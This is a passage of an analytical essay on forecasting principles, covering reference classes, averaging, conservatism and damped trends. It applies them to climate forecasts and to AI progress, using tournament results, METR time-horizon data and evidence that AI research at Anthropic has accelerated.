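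An AI version would need a precise question, such as whether AI will be able to do nearly all office work by 2040, and experts who know the history of technology as well as AI. Direct experience of the analogous cases would be hard to find, since nobody alive took part in the industrial revolution, for example. The choice of cases could also decide the answer. Suppose three of five experts rate the atomic bomb as the most similar case, because it was built a few years after the discovery of fission, and two choose fusion power, which has fallen short of forecasts for decades. The forecast would be that AI will meet the 2040 date. If one expert switched from the bomb to fusion, the forecast would reverse, even with no new information about AI.

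Green and Armstrong's own work on climate shows how much the selection of cases matters. They applied the method to what they called the "global warming alarm". Green's *The Global Warming Alarm* describes how they searched the literature and asked experts for similar cases, then kept 26 of the 71 proposed. According to *Forecasting global climate change* (2015), the alarming forecasts were wrong in every case, and 23 of the alarms had led to government action.

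In *Interesting flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". The first problem is that people tend to remember a warning that proved correct as a discovery rather than an alarm, so a search for alarms will turn up mostly false ones. The forecast also conflicts with the physical evidence that greenhouse gases are warming the planet. A critic of AI risk could build a similar list from old scares about technology, and a worried researcher could build the opposite list from technologies that did great harm.

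The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this objection further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. To estimate a probability from experience, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. An insurer, for example, can use the accident records of drivers in the same city. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters also lack a reliable theory like the one they have for asteroid impacts.

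The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has defended using reference classes even for events that look unique, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that extinction by AI is far more unusual than Tetlock's examples. Their argument is persuasive about extinction but weaker against AI timelines, because a forecaster can usefully compare a timeline with past predictions about computers or with measured progress on tests.

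### Combining forecasts, and a tournament that tested it

Armstrong usually advises averaging several experts' forecasts when no single expert deserves much trust. Suppose one forecaster expects advanced AI in 2030 and another in 2050, which average to 2040. If advanced AI arrives in 2036, the two forecasters miss by 6 and 14 years, or 10 on average, while the combined forecast misses by only 4. If it arrives in 2027, they miss by 3 and 23 years, or 13 on average, and the combined forecast also misses by 13. Averaging doesn't reduce the error in the second case because both forecasters expected AI too late.

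People who read the same research and work in the same field may well err in the same direction. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this problem for forecasts of extinction from AI. They argue that belief in the power of AI attracts people to AI research, so averaging the opinions of AI researchers could preserve an exaggerated fear of AI.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows a shared error in the other direction, about AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and by 2025 it could score 38 of their 172 questions. These are the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them:

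| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, so averaging their forecasts could not have corrected the error. For the Olympiad, the mean of the two probabilities is about 5 per cent.

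The experts did better than the superforecasters here, but this is limited evidence against the seer-sucker theory because the four results are closely related, and one general advance in language models could produce them all. Experts also expected more progress in climate technology, where they were less accurate than superforecasters. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts may expect more from technology than superforecasters do, which could explain both their better AI forecasts and their worse hydrogen forecast.

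Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of the participants' forecasts was substantially more accurate than the typical individual's, as Armstrong would have predicted, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100, so the scores are not a guide to whose long-range views to trust. Other questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

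## Whether a conservative forecast can foresee abrupt change

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress. Whether following a rule to be conservative would lead to the same mistake depends on what "conservative" means.

Armstrong and colleagues considered and rejected a narrow sense of "conservative", in which a forecaster predicts less change whenever the situation is uncertain. A poor country that has just removed large barriers to trade and investment will probably grow faster than before, so a forecaster who lowered its predicted growth would be ignoring what economists know. They also give the example of a baked-bean seller with a small market share that cuts its price by 20 per cent. Forecasting no change in sales would not be conservative, because it would ignore evidence of how buyers of similar products respond to lower prices.

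Armstrong and colleagues defined a conservative forecast as one consistent with cumulative knowledge, so a conservative forecast can predict large change. They applied this definition to Moore's law, under which computer performance had doubled roughly every two years for half a century. They saw reason to expect the causes of this growth to persist, so a forecaster who assumed a slowdown without strong evidence that those causes had changed would not be conservative. They also advised against damping a trend when an important change is about to strengthen it, such as a large tax cut, the end of a tariff or a much improved product.

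A conservative forecaster can therefore predict an abrupt change whose cause is already known. But it is hard to decide which inventors to believe, because almost all of them think their product is a substantial improvement.

### Claims that this time is different

Armstrong and colleagues were suspicious of the common belief that one's own situation lies outside past experience, which they found especially popular among chief executives and political leaders. Investors who acted on this belief lost heavily on assets from Dutch tulip bulbs to dot-com shares. Green and colleagues add that forecasters have a motive to claim "this situation is different", because it lets them ignore existing knowledge and give clients the forecast they want. Anyone who expects a break should therefore produce evidence, either by testing the effects of the recent change or by examining how similar cases turned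 out. Without such evidence, the forecaster should stay with the historical record.

The demand for evidence is reasonable, but the premise about past failures is weak, since speculative bubbles are famous because they burst. A fair test would also count the people who correctly said that things had changed and the breaks that nobody expected.

In 1938, the trend in the power of explosives gave no sign of the atomic bomb, but a well-informed forecaster could have foreseen it. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission that December, and by August 1939 Albert Einstein had signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima six years later was more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bombs of the war.

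There was no such warning before the advance in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had been 23 kelvin since 1973. In 1986 and 1987 physicists found ceramics that raised it to 93 kelvin, and no accepted theory had predicted them. A forecaster who followed cumulative knowledge could have foreseen the bomb but would have missed the ceramics. Two cases cannot show how common each kind of abrupt change is, and someone forecasting AI would need to know that before deciding how much probability to assign to surprises.

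### The climate audit

Armstrong's work on climate shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as knowledge. In 2007 Green and Armstrong audited the forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They rated its procedures against 89 forecasting principles and found violations of 72, including the advice to compare the track records of different methods. Armstrong and colleagues later cited the audit as proof that the IPCC's methods were invalid. Armstrong preferred a forecast of no change in temperature, and he challenged Al Gore, the former American vice-president and climate campaigner, to bet on the IPCC's forecast instead. Gore did not accept, but Armstrong set up a website to track the result.

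*Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (Gavin, 2007) is a reply published on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. Gavin thought most of the principles were common sense but objected to how Green and Armstrong had applied them. They appeared to have read one chapter of the IPCC report and consulted none of the roughly twenty groups that build climate models. They had marked the models down for a lack of out-of-sample tests, although modellers had reproduced ancient climates that were not used to tune the models and had forecast the effects of the Pinatubo eruption. The models also use physics to calculate how the climate responds to a change such as more greenhouse gas, rather than extending past temperatures into the future.

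Gavin dismissed the wager as a bet on year-to-year weather noise. The IPCC projected about 0.2 °C of warming per decade, so the warming expected over a few years is smaller than the usual difference between one year and the next. The warming is clear over a longer period, since the ten years from 2015 to 2024 were the warmest on record and 2024 was more than half a degree warmer than 2007. The IPCC's rate implies a rise of a little over 0.3 °C over those seventeen years. That was too low for 2024, which a natural warming of the Pacific made unusually hot, but the no-change forecast was much further off.

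Both sides could say they were following cumulative knowledge. Green and Armstrong gave most weight to knowledge about forecasting methods, while the climate scientists relied on knowledge about the atmosphere. The Golden Rule requires both, and here the physics should have ruled out a no-change forecast. It is also hard to see why Armstrong trusted the causes behind Moore's law, which no law of nature guarantees, more than the warming effect of greenhouse gases. The audit's score was precise but depended on the raters' understanding of climate models.

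### How damping works

When the causes of a trend are uncertain, a forecaster can damp it. The standard formula for a forecast *h* periods ahead is:

forecast = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend

The level is the present value, the trend is the change per period, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each successive step. If φ is 1, the trend is not damped.

It makes sense to measure exponential growth in doublings. Suppose a technology has been doubling once per period and the damping parameter φ is 0.8. The forecast then adds 0.8 of a doubling in the first period, 0.64 in the second, and so on. After five periods it has added about 2.7 doublings, or 6.5-fold growth, compared with five doublings, or 32-fold growth, without damping. Over any horizon, the total never exceeds 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4 doublings, or 16-fold growth. Half a century of Moore's law is about 25 doublings, or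 more than 30-million-fold growth, so a forecast with this much damping would have been far too low.

In 2006, Everette Gardner concluded that it was hard to beat a damped trend applied to every series. Green and colleagues report that he expressed reservations about three guidelines on when to damp in a later commentary on the Golden Rule. One covers forecast horizons longer than the historical data and had been tested only once. Another advises forecasters to move a short-term trend towards the long-term one when the two point in different directions, and Gardner noted that no comparative study supports it.

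The third tells forecasters to damp a trend heavily when it runs against its causal forces. Green and colleagues defended it with "five comparative studies", but these seem to be five collections of data in one paper by Armstrong and Collopy. In the first collection, of twenty annual series, ignoring the trend cut the error by 18 per cent one year ahead and 40 per cent six years ahead. This is useful evidence for checking the causes of a trend, but it doesn't help much when experts disagree about them, as they do with AI.

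### What to hold constant in AI's time horizon

Forecasters most often apply these choices to AI's time horizon on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months for the most recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It considered three scenarios: the fast trend continues, the slow trend continues, or growth returns from the fast trend to the slow one by the end of 2026.

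A forecaster can hold the level, the growth rate or the acceleration constant. The table starts from the time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported in May 2026 for an 80 per cent success rate, and projects it 35 months ahead, to April 2029.

| What the forecaster assumes | Time horizon in April 2029 |
|---|---|
| No change | 3 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months, damped with φ = 0.8 | 20 hours |
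| Doubling every 7 months | 99 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months for a year, then every 7 months | about 325 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | about 3,200 hours |
| First doubling in 3.5 months, each later one 10 per cent quicker | infinite |

The no-change forecast ignores seven years of steady growth, so it is not conservative here. At the other extreme, a small assumption about acceleration leads to a forecast of an infinite time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-curve because growth showed no sign of slowing.

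Armstrong would have started with the longest relevant series. In one study he and his colleagues cite, the same model predicted rising fertility from five years of data and falling fertility from thirty. The seven-month trend is based on a record longer than the 35-month forecast, while the 3.5-month trend is based on a shorter one. When the record is shorter than the forecast, they recommend damping the trend or averaging it with trends from similar series. Their discussion of Moore's law suggests moving the fast trend back towards the slow one, as in the fourth row of the table. But that advice assumes that the causes of growth have not changed much.

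The measurements are also uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". The growth rate of the horizons seems more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

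Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth as models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range could come from measuring progress on a time scale, but this cannot explain rapid growth at horizons of several hours.

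The choice of series matters even more when forecasting AI's effect on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in the OpenAI data. This gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by nearly three years if the horizon doubled every seven months. Naam also found that the gap was growing, so a forecaster could not correct for it by shifting the benchmark trend by a fixed number of years.

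### Whether the causes have changed

The best evidence of a change in causes comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

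This would be a new causal force, of the kind Armstrong and colleagues had in mind when they warned against damping. But outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Full disclosure is one of the Golden Rule's guidelines, and Armstrong criticised American government researchers for withholding their data on polar bears. He would probably have objected here too, although Anthropic's reason for secrecy was to avoid helping its competitors.

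The published data also fit a less dramatic interpretation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and suggested that Anthropic's larger Mythos models had brought a single jump, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A forecaster who mistook that one-time jump for faster growth would wrongly project the same gain every year. This would not be the first acceleration with a known cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found one in several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, though the evidence came mainly from programming and mathematics.

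Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be speeding up research labour if it has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.

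As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more help to keep the same pace. Cotra took this into account and estimated that the current speed-up is tenfold, though the figure is very uncertain. AI is becoming more helpful while new ideas are becoming harder to find. Progress would slow if AI's help stopped growing, but if that help kept compounding, a simple extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. Armstrong advised forecasting opposing forces separately, and Cotra's calculation is a start, although its inputs are rough assumptions.

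Before METR's report, none of the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the even-odds date for a "superhuman AI researcher" earlier than the end of 2028. This milestone is roughly when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. After the report, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues warned that experts tend to give recent and vivid events too much weight, and this revision relies heavily on one recent report.

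METR's finding is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. It meets Armstrong's demand well enough that a forecaster should no longer assume a return to the old pace. But it does not justify projecting further acceleration, which depends on how the two opposing forces develop, and there is little published evidence about them.

### Improbable events and precaution

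Even a forecaster who thinks an abrupt change unlikely may need to take it seriously. Green and colleagues report that Emre Soyer and Robin Hogarth, who study how people interpret forecasts, warned in a commentary on the Golden Rule that missing improbable events can have dire consequences. Green and colleagues agreed that regression models are prone to missing such events, since they leave out causes that hardly varied in the past. They recommended listing every factor known to be important and adding up the effects. This could help with a change like the atomic bomb, but not with one whose cause nobody has yet discovered.

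More broadly, Green and colleagues replied that forecasting and precaution are separate jobs. They said forecasters should estimate the likelihood and effects of different events, and decision-makers should then weigh the costs and benefits of acting. They rejected the precautionary principle, which they took to mean acting against any imaginable catastrophe, whatever the forecasts. They argued that because extreme warming and extreme cooling are both possible, the principle would require governments to prevent both at once.

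The separation is sensible, but it requires more than a point forecast. Suppose an abrupt advance in AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of $1,000 billion, and a government could halve that chance by spending $5 billion. The spending would reduce the expected loss from $20 billion to $10 billion, a benefit of twice its cost. The government can see this only if the forecaster reports the 2 per cent chance, because the most likely outcome is no loss. Goodwin pointed out that researchers had yet to show how far the Golden Rule improves forecasts of probabilities.
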